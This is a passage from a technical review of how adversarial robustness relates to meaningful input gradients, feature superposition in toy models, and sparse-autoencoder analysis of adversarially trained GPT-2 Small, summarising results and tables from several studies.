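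The objection does not affect the results that involve no masking. AT-BMC's better match with human highlights is still evidence of plausibility. Chen and Ji's comparison also holds, except for the part that used LIME, which builds its explanations from texts with missing words. Their comparison is a reason not to expect too much from robustness alone, because ordinary adversarial training made transformers' explanations less consistent more often than it made them more consistent.

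## Training models to have meaningful gradients

In the experiments described so far, researchers made a model robust and then checked whether it had become easier to interpret. Some researchers have instead trained a model's gradients to be meaningful and then measured its robustness. If the two properties are closely tied, training for one should also produce the other, but if either can appear alone, a robust language model might still have unreadable gradients.

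### Image classifiers that copy saliency maps

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained image classifiers to match saliency maps from another network. Their loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda_d\cos\big(J_c(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\lVert J_c(x)\rVert$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, J_c(x) is the gradient of the correct class's logit, and I(x) is the target map. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the map. The third term penalises large gradients, which can improve robustness regardless of what the map shows.

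The target maps came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues smoothed them with SmoothGrad and set small values to zero. For comparison, they also used maps from a standard network and maps whose pixels they had put in random order. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, they found:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
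| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on gradient size, no maps | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Even scrambled maps raised accuracy under attack to 29.2%, so much of the gain came from smaller gradients. Unscrambled maps added another 17 percentage points. On MNIST, scrambling more of each map reduced robustness even though the gradients also became smaller, so gradient size cannot explain the whole effect. But the researchers tuned λ_d and λ_m for maps from a robust network and reused the values elsewhere, which may have put the other maps at a disadvantage.

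A larger problem is that the useful maps came from a robust network, so training on them may just pass on that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the maps, which makes them easier to read, usually improved robustness further. In one MNIST test, a network trained on smoothed maps had 41.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.1% for the network that supplied the maps. Smoothing also helped with maps from a standard network, raising accuracy under the CIFAR-10 attack from 16.7% to 28.0%. But that is no better than the 29.2% for scrambled maps and far below the 46.6% for smoothed maps from a robust network.

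### Targets that need no robust network

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, argue that copying gradients from a robust network cannot settle the question, because it relies on earlier adversarial training. They trained the gradient of every class logit f_k towards a target g(x, k) that did not come from a robust network:

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\,g(x,k)\big)\Big)$$

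For example, the "horse" gradient for a photograph of a dog should show how to make the picture more like a horse. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so this loss does not directly penalise large gradients.

Three of the four kinds of target had the form g(x, k) = r_k − x, which points from the image towards a representative r_k of class k. The representative was one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the image in the class closest to x. The fourth kind came from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make a noisy image x_t more typical of a class and how to make it more typical of images in general. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part specific to the class:

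$$\nabla\log p(k\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training | Clean images | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
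| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest image in class | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. With only 5,000 training images from another dataset, the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. The simpler targets did not work everywhere; the class averages gave only 13.7% in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

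A small example suggests why this training might help. Ganz and colleagues trained a small network, with and without gradient targets, to classify points from two classes that lay on a line in a plane. Both versions classified every test point correctly, but the standard network's decision boundary ran close to the data. Its accuracy under attack was 0%, compared with 75.5% for the version trained with targets. This fits the theory that gradients become meaningful when a model is less sensitive to changes that lead off the data manifold.

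But training on the targets may also lead the network to classify in a robust way. The logits f_k(x) = −½‖x − r_k‖² have the gradient r_k − x, and a network with these logits would choose the class whose representative r_k is closest to the picture x. Because such a network compares whole pictures, faint patterns have little effect, whether or not people find the gradients meaningful. The trained networks' gradients matched the targets only partly, but even using one arbitrary picture per class as the representative gave considerable robustness. Ganz and colleagues did not test scrambled targets for comparison, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

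Later image research often accepts that robustness leads to meaningful gradients and vice versa. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites Ganz and colleagues for the claim that meaningful gradients improve robustness. It also found that the gradients used to reconstruct images from more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure.

### Readable saliency maps without robustness

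*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes training gradients to match a simpler target, the edges in each image. An ImageNet transformer whose class gradients were trained this way reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for standard training and 56.2% for adversarial training. Its saliency maps followed the edges slightly more closely than those of the adversarially trained network (correlations of 0.61 and 0.56), even though it was less robust.

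In another version, the researchers trained the saliency map itself, which shows the size of each pixel's gradient but not its sign. The maps came to match the edges in the images, but the network did not become robust. It had learned a shortcut in which the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from place to place, which the maps don't show.

### A pilot on sentence vectors

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, applied the idea to text. Their pilot used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each sentence into a vector h. They left DistilBERT unchanged and trained a classifier on h to sort Amazon reviews into 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three star ratings.

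The loss was almost the same as Ganz and colleagues' loss, but used the gradient with respect to h. The target was u_k − h, where u_k is the vector of a random sentence from class k. On average, this target points roughly towards the class average. The classifier was 12 to 17 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary training in all five attack settings. One of the attacks doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to fully explain the improvement.

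The pilot doesn't report accuracy without an attack, so some of the gain could come from the classifier being more accurate in general. The attacks made small numerical changes rather than replacing words. Nobody tried to interpret the gradients, and a gradient with respect to a whole sentence's vector cannot show which words mattered.

A second version used the input itself as the target for every class, and the resulting model was less robust than one trained ordinarily. Adding ½‖h‖² to every logit moves all the gradients towards this target without changing any prediction, which may be why the second version did not help. However, the edge experiment shows that a target unrelated to the class can sometimes work.

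### Predicting tokens from their gradients

The image method does not transfer directly to a language model's tokens. A single token, like a single pixel, means little without its context, and computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would cost too much. Gabrielli and colleagues therefore trained a model so that the gradient at each token embedding would predict a token of the input. They call this inverse language modelling. Each training step has four parts:

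1. The model predicts each next token as usual, which gives the ordinary loss L_CE.
2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each token embedding eᵢ.
3. A function φ turns the embedding and its gradient into one vector. After normalisation, the model's output matrix W turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. A second loss compares the resulting probabilities with the actual input tokens.

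In symbols, the prediction for position i and the total loss are

$$\hat{x}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\varphi(e_i,\nabla_{e_i}L_{\text{CE}})\big)\Big),\qquad L=L_{\text{CE}}+2\,L_{\text{CE}}(x,\hat{x})$$

Normally, W turns the model's last activation vector into a prediction of the next token. Here it also turns gradients into predictions of the input.

Gabrielli and colleagues tried two choices of φ. The "value" version uses the gradient alone. The "direction" version uses eᵢ − ∇L_CE, which is where one step of gradient descent would move the embedding to make the text more likely. They combined each version with three tasks:

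- **Identity:** the model sees the whole text and predicts every token from its own gradient.
- **BERT-like:** padding replaces some of the tokens, and the model predicts the missing ones from the gradients at those positions.
- **Inv-First:** padding replaces only the first token, and the model predicts it.

The model was a transformer with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

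The direction version of Identity has a shortcut. The model uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output, so an embedding tends to score highest for its own token. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. If the first token's gradient is (0.2, −0.3), then eᵢ − ∇L_CE is (0.8, 0.3), and the first token still scores highest. If the gradient is (0.7, −0.9), then eᵢ − ∇L_CE is (0.3, 0.9), and the second token scores highest.

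A gradient of zero would also give the right answer, so training can succeed by making gradients smaller without making them more informative. Smaller gradients alone can improve robustness, as the image experiments showed. Gabrielli and colleagues do not report gradient sizes, so it's unclear how much smaller gradients contributed.

### How much of the input the models recovered

To test inversion, Gabrielli and colleagues hid the beginning of a story and worked backwards from the rest. At each step, the method used gradients to suggest tokens for the previous position and kept the candidate texts with the lowest perplexity. They measured robustness with GCG, the attack that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps. The main results were:

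| Training | Use of gradient | Hidden tokens recovered | Correct token in correct position | Attack success | Perplexity on normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 20.9% | 2.4% | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| Identity | Value | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% | 5.07 |
| BERT-like | Value | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5.79 |
| Inv-First | Value | 11.3% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 8.41 |
| Identity | Direction | 22.5% | 2.5% | 82.8% | 5.08 |
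| BERT-like | Direction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 85.5% | 5.42 |
| Inv-First | Direction | 13.3% | 2.4% | 89.3% | 6.82 |

The best variant recovered 22.5% of the hidden tokens, compared with 20.9% for the standard model. This measure counts distinct tokens in any order, so common words and punctuation contribute to it. When the position also had to be right, the two models scored 2.5% and 2.4%. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Gabrielli and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

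The recovered text was not close in meaning either. In one story, a father in a garden hands over a small shovel and a bag of bulbs. The best variant's reconstruction included "But he does not want to play with the towers." Overall, the best variant's reconstructions averaged 0.30 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.28 for the standard model's.

The Identity task may prepare a model poorly for inversion. The model trains with the correct token in place and only has to reproduce it, but during inversion that token is unknown, so the method starts with a guess based on the neighbouring token. The model may then just return the guess. The BERT-like and Inv-First variants did train on missing tokens, yet they recovered fewer tokens than the standard model. They started from padding instead of a guess, so comparing them with Identity is not entirely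 fair.

### Robustness to a gradient-guided attack

In this experiment, GCG searches for a nonsensical opening that makes the original continuation more likely than the real opening does. The paper also describes success as the number of tokens that match between the model's responses to the two openings, so it is unclear exactly what the success rates measure.

The best inverting variant lowered the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 82.8%, so most attacks still succeeded. The variant's perplexity on normal text rose only slightly, from 4.83 to 5.08.

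Models that recovered more tokens were not consistently more robust. All six variants resisted the attack better than the standard model, although five of them recovered fewer tokens. The direction version of BERT-like recovered only 0.1% of tokens but resisted the attack almost as well as the best inverting variant. The modest gains in robustness may come from something other than readable gradients, such as smaller gradients or a general effect of the extra loss.

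The successful attack texts also stayed unnatural. Gabrielli and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate model, Llama-3.2-1B. The real openings averaged about 44, while successful attacks averaged 17,344 against the standard model and between 8,322 and 12,345 against the six variants. In robust image classifiers, by contrast, following the gradient far enough produces recognisable features of another class. This test is stricter than the image one because GCG does not try to write natural text, but the results give no sign that the gradients had begun to point towards sensible wording.

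### The variant with 0.8% attack success

The value version of BERT-like cut GCG's success rate to 0.8% but recovered only 2.9% of the hidden tokens. If its robustness is real, a language model can be very robust to GCG while its gradients reveal little about the input. But the low success rate could also be due to gradient masking, because GCG chooses its candidates using the gradients that the training altered.

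The training may even make those gradients steer the attack away from the correct token. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss, and the value version trains it to point towards the correct token. A first-order estimate then predicts that swapping in that token would raise the loss, so GCG would tend to leave it off the shortlist. This cannot be the full explanation, since the attack succeeded 85 to 88% of the time against the other two value versions.

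The successful attacks also look unusual. They lowered the loss by an average of 3.01, compared with 2.31 for the standard model. The average KL divergence, which measures how much the attack changed the model's output probabilities, was 54.19, compared with 2.19 to 2.47 for all the other models. A value that large means some of the probabilities had become extreme, which is one known cause of masking. But these averages are weak evidence because they come from the few attacks that succeeded.

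Gabrielli and colleagues retrained this variant from scratch and got the same result. That makes a one-off accident unlikely, but a masked model would also give the same result when retrained. They say the result needs deeper investigation.

To help settle the matter, researchers could also try random token swaps, or reuse attack texts that had worked against the standard model. If these succeeded more often than GCG, the gradients would be masking the model's weakness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports checks of this kind for an image network trained to have small gradients. The network classified 63.6% of images correctly when the attack used another network's gradients, and 54% when the same attack used the network's own. The attack therefore worked better with the network's own gradients, as it should without masking.

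### What a trained gradient explains

Even a gradient that recovered the whole input might not explain the model's output. Inverse language modelling trains a model so that the gradient at each position identifies the token there, regardless of how much that token affected the prediction. For example, the gradient could identify "the" perfectly in a sentence where "the" had no effect on the prediction.

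Training can make gradients a poor guide to what a model's predictions depend on. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a text model with a second model that dominated its gradients but left its predictions unaffected. They could make saliency maps highlight words such as "the" and "of" instead of the words that mattered to the prediction.

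Training can also make gradients clearer by improving a classifier's implicit model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, treat the classifier's logits as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. They trained this model to match real images more closely, which made the gradients more structured, but accuracy on a 100-class dataset fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. They argue that such gradients reflect the implicit model and may reveal little about how the classifier tells the classes apart.

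Gabrielli and colleagues did not test whether their gradients were faithful, for example by removing the tokens with the highest attributions. The 2026 version of *Inverse Language Modeling Towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* claims less for inversion, presenting it as a way to find plausible inputs rather than the exact prompt, but still describes the method as a form of gradient-based interpretability.

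Plausible inputs can be found without training the model to have meaningful gradients. *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï) searches for prompts that lead unmodified language models to a chosen output. The method represents each position in the prompt as a mixture of tokens, so that gradients can adjust it gradually. It found 10- and 80-token prompts for 20-token outputs in several models. A useful test of inverse language modelling would therefore compare it with methods like this one on a larger model. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest Llama-3.2-1B as a next step, but no results at that scale seem to have appeared.

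## Toy models linking robustness to superposition

Superposition is the main proposed reason why robust training might simplify a network's internals as well as its input gradients. If attacks exploit the overlap between features, training against attacks should reduce that overlap, which would make the features easier to tell apart. Researchers have tested this mainly in toy models, where they choose the features and can measure the overlap exactly.

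### How small pushes add up

Suppose a network stores two features as directions of length 1, about 78° apart, with a dot product of 0.2. To read the first feature, the network takes the dot product of its activation vector with the first direction. If only the second feature is active, with a value of 1, the reading for the first is 0.2 instead of 0, an error called interference. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.2 from the reading and using a ReLU to replace negative results with zero, but this also lowers correct readings by 0.2.

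Now suppose the first feature overlaps in the same way with 25 others. On normal inputs few of them are active at once, so the subtraction still removes most of the interference. But an attacker can raise all 25 by 0.1. Each adds only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the reading of the first feature, so together they add 0.5. After the subtraction, the reading is 0.3, although the feature is absent.

This change has a length of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. The attacker could have got the same reading by raising the first feature itself by 0.5, so the fair comparison is between the best attacks of equal length. If a feature has a dot product of c with each of m others, the best attack of length ε shifts its reading, before the subtraction, by

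$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+mc^2}$$

With ε = 0.5, the shift is 0.5 if the feature overlaps with no others. One overlap barely increases it, to 0.51, but 25 overlaps increase it to 0.71. In a deep network, the false readings from one layer also become inputs to the next, where they can cause further interference.

### Vulnerability rises with superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then reconstruct it:

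$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b corresponds to the subtraction in the example. With five features and two dimensions, the solution depended on sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero. When features were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Opposite pairs do little harm because their interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

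The researchers then attacked larger toy networks with perturbations that had 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and passed back no gradient, a form of gradient masking. Instead, they calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps in WᵀW and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data might not reduce this vulnerability, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

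If superposition causes vulnerability, robust models should represent fewer features, perform worse and perhaps be easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with a norm 80% of the input's. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

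Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks at different levels of sparsity, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability to the calculated attacks had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. They relied more on a standard attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability to this attack followed the same general trend but dipped where networks stored their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

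In these experiments, sparsity changes the inputs as well as the superposition, so the correlation alone doesn't show which one causes the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make networks look more robust because more ReLUs stay off, which would hide the effect rather than create it. They also tested whether robustness reduces superposition by training networks on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than standard networks at the same sparsity. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

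The measure of superposition in these experiments can change even when the number of features doesn't. It adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions and divides by the number of dimensions, so a feature counts as one only if its direction has length 1. Shortening every direction by 10% would lower the measure by 19%. The robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others.

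### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If features overlap, an attack should change seemingly irrelevant parts of the input in a predictable way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

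The network compresses the input with a matrix W_e and scores each class c with a direction w_c. The change δ that most favours class b over class a is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

In these networks, the direction that scores a class is also roughly the direction that stores the evidence for it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class if that class's direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. Suppose w_a = (1, 0) and w_b = (0, 1). If the third direction is (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with w_b − w_a is 0, and the attack does not change the evidence for that class. If it is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.42, and the attack reduces that evidence.

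PGD found attacks very close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence about superposition, because in any linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a), with or without overlap. Varying the number of classes per dimension gives better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In a further experiment, accuracy under attack fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension rose:

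| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Some of the fall may have another cause, since adding classes can also make the contest between the top two closer.

The overlaps also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

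Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final one. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. In these networks, the overlaps therefore explain the attacks well only when the layer is very narrow, which also reduces accuracy. The network with two dimensions was 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten. Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

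However, reducing overlap at the end of the network by widening the layer did not make the image classifiers robust. Their accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Attacks may exploit overlap in earlier layers or some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

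### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies the effect of adversarial training in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the training data, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of the other 70, "non-robust" features by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if the network gave it a direction shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels, 88% and 90%.

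The choice of amplitudes largely determined which features the network would drop. The attack could be 10% as long as the average input, and nearly all of the input's length came from the large features. Elimadi's recipe for the data gives a perturbation radius of about 0.9 when features are zero 90% of the time and about 1.35 when they are zero 78% of the time. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can change it by several times its full size, but it can change an active robust feature by less than a third.

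Dropping the small features also increases the loss least. The network minimises squared error, so leaving out a non-robust feature adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss on any input, while leaving out a robust one can add 6² = 36. Any pressure to store fewer features would therefore remove the small ones first, so we learn little more from the perfect match between the dropped features and the non-robust labels.

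The amplitudes don't fully explain why adversarial training dropped 70 features when standard training on the same data sometimes kept all 100. Adversarial training may have kept 30 partly because 30 features can fit into 15 dimensions as opposite pairs, which cause little harmful interference. Elimadi found that the features networks kept tended to form such pairs.

In another experiment, Elimadi gave every feature the same range of values, so differences in amplitude could not affect the result. Adversarially trained networks again dropped more features than standard ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. But Elimadi had chosen those levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features. At 70% sparsity or less, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98% or more, both kept them all. The experiment therefore shows the effect only under some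 conditions.

Elimadi acknowledges that the model only approximates the original distinction. The network reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, and the results can depend on the ratio of the amplitudes. A harder test would be to make some features fragile without making them small, then check whether adversarial training still drops them.

### Image networks that lose or gain features

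Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, of varying robustness. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation.

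Robust networks are usually less accurate and may discard some of the information in an image. If their activations vary in fewer ways, an SAE could reconstruct them more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested this measure for confounds.

Gorton and Lewis also found that a PGD attack raised the average number of active SAE features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351. This is expected if the attack works through many overlapping features. But a one-step attack raised the average only to 128, and an SAE may poorly describe the unusual activations that attacked images produce.

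Bereska and colleagues reached a different conclusion about adversarial training by counting features. They first calculate each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features F, and the amount of superposition ψ in a layer with N neurons, are then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

If four features each have a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. With two neurons, ψ is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. A ψ above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it could without interference. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the SAE-based measure correlated with it at 0.94.

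If adversarial training always reduced superposition, F should fall in every network. Bereska and colleagues trained networks of several kinds and sizes on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, using increasingly strong attacks, and found no universal reduction:

| Network and task | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Rise, up to twofold |
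| Small networks, three classes | Often rise under weak attacks, then fall under stronger ones |
| Small networks, ten classes | Fall, by up to 60% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rise, up to fourfold |

The effect also depended on network size. Networks with one layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. When the researchers cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its normal width, the increase in features in its deep layers disappeared.

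They explain the pattern with two regimes. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard for a network of that size, and adversarial training makes the network keep fewer features, as the toy models suggest. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity, and adversarial training makes it add features that help it resist attacks.

This explanation could reconcile the two sets of results. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and the one that gained features only ten, so theirs may have been in the scarcity regime. But the studies also used different measures, and reconstruction error doesn't necessarily move in the same direction as the number of effective features.

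The regimes describe the existing results better than they predict new ones. Bereska and colleagues do not calculate a ratio of task difficulty to capacity that would show in advance which regime a network is in. Several of their results also don't fit the regimes well, such as some networks having fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the early and deep layers of one ResNet-18 moving in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that small perturbations can easily exploit the simple patterns in early layers, while deep layers can safely add features that carry more meaning.

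The measure has limits. F depends on the SAE, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks analysed in the same way. F can also rise without any new features, as it would if the four features with unequal shares became equally active. F counts features but doesn't measure the angles between them, and a layer with fewer effective features than neurons can add some without creating any overlap.

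Adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features in a network, so robust models can't be easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features to untangle. Bereska and colleagues therefore argue that simple explanations of why these models seem more interpretable are incomplete. They suggest that robust training may replace meaningless shortcuts with richer features that people recognise, or that it may make networks easier to interpret only in the scarcity regime. The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder, which gained units that detect nameable concepts, fits the first possibility. However, a network with more features could still be harder to reverse-engineer, even if each feature is easier to name.

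### Which regime a language model might be in

No study has established whether large language models are in the scarcity or the abundance regime, so any answer is conjecture. The main argument for scarcity is that predicting internet text is extremely demanding. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the task involves a long tail of useful concepts, so a larger model has more capacity but also more concepts worth representing. Llama 3 8B, for example, has to score more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, or over 31 tokens per dimension. Larger models also seem to need larger SAE dictionaries, which suggests that the number of features grows with model size. If capacity stays scarce, adversarial training should reduce the number of features.

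However, Bereska and colleagues suggest that very large models may not be limited by capacity at all. The task used in adversarial training may also matter. Training a large model to refuse harmful requests under attack is closer to two-class classification than to predicting text from across the internet, so the model might have room to add defensive features. The effect could also vary by layer, as it did in ResNet-18.

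The only direct evidence from a language model is weak, but it suggests the scarcity regime. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 used fewer SAE features on a task than the standard model, and an SAE could reconstruct its activations slightly more accurately. But GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and neither result uses the measure that defines the regimes. Bereska and colleagues say language models with billions of parameters still need testing.

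## The internals of adversarially trained language models

Results from toy networks and image classifiers lead to conflicting predictions about what adversarial training does to a language model's features. Elimadi's toy-model paper left open whether less superposition would make a real model easier to interpret. The most direct evidence comes from Elimadi's next study (September 2026), which compared standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have studied how robust chat models represent the refusal of harmful requests.

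### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi first tried to train the models from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens. The standard model barely learned the test task, reaching 55.4% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. A version trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack, so it had learned to withstand only the attack it trained on.

Elimadi therefore started from OpenAI's released model and continued training seven copies of it on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy, the standard model, only learned to predict the next token. The other six minimised a mixture of two losses:

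$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here L_clean is the ordinary loss and L_adv is the loss after a ten-step attack on the token embeddings. The weight α was 0.2 or 0.5, and the perturbation radius was 5, 7.5 or 10% of the average embedding length. The standard model was also trained on the extra text, so the text cannot explain differences between the models.

The test task was indirect object identification, where the model had to finish the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Half of the prompts named Mary first and the other half John, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the name that appears first. The score was the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, and an answer counted as correct if the score was positive.

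All seven models answered between 99.4% and 99.6% of 1,000 prompts correctly. If their accuracy had differed more, a robust model might have had a smaller circuit just because it had partly lost the ability to do the task. Even with accuracy this close to 100%, the models could still differ in how much higher they score the right name than the wrong one.

For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the most robust of the four models that passed the check for gradient masking. It was trained with a radius of 10% and α = 0.5. The ten-step attack raised its loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

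### Activations and features

Elimadi trained SAEs on each model's residual stream as it enters block 8 of 12. Averaged over three SAEs per model with different random starting points, the mean squared reconstruction error was 1.160 for the standard model and 1.129 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The ranges of errors for the two models did not overlap.

Shorter activations do not explain the robust model's lower error. When the SAEs processed activations rescaled to a common length, the training loss was still 12% lower for the robust model.

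However, reconstruction error did not fall steadily as robustness increased. Two of the other robust models were almost equally hard to attack, but one had an error 2.5% below the standard model's and the other only 0.8% below. At each radius, the model trained with α = 0.5 was more robust than the one trained with α = 0.2, but its error was slightly higher. The error therefore depends on both how robust a model is and how it became robust.

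As a check that doesn't use an SAE, Elimadi measured how the variance of the activations is spread over different directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th largest direction, the measure is the exponent a in

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-a}$$

A larger exponent means that more of the variation lies in the leading directions. Averaged over layers, the exponent was 0.923 in the standard model and 0.987 in the chosen robust one. At these exponents, the 100th direction would have 11.9% as much variance as the 10th in the standard model and 10.3% as much in the robust one. The change is small, but the exponent rose with every increase in robustness across the seven models.

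The difference was larger for the features involved in the task. Elimadi counted every SAE feature that was active at any of the three mentions of names or at the final token. The standard model had 1,612 such features and the robust model had 1,196, or 26% fewer. Two more SAEs for each model gave similar counts.

Elimadi then estimated how much each feature i contributed to the score Y:

$$A_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_{i,t}}\big(f_{i,t}^{\text{clean}}-f_{i,t}^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\right]$$

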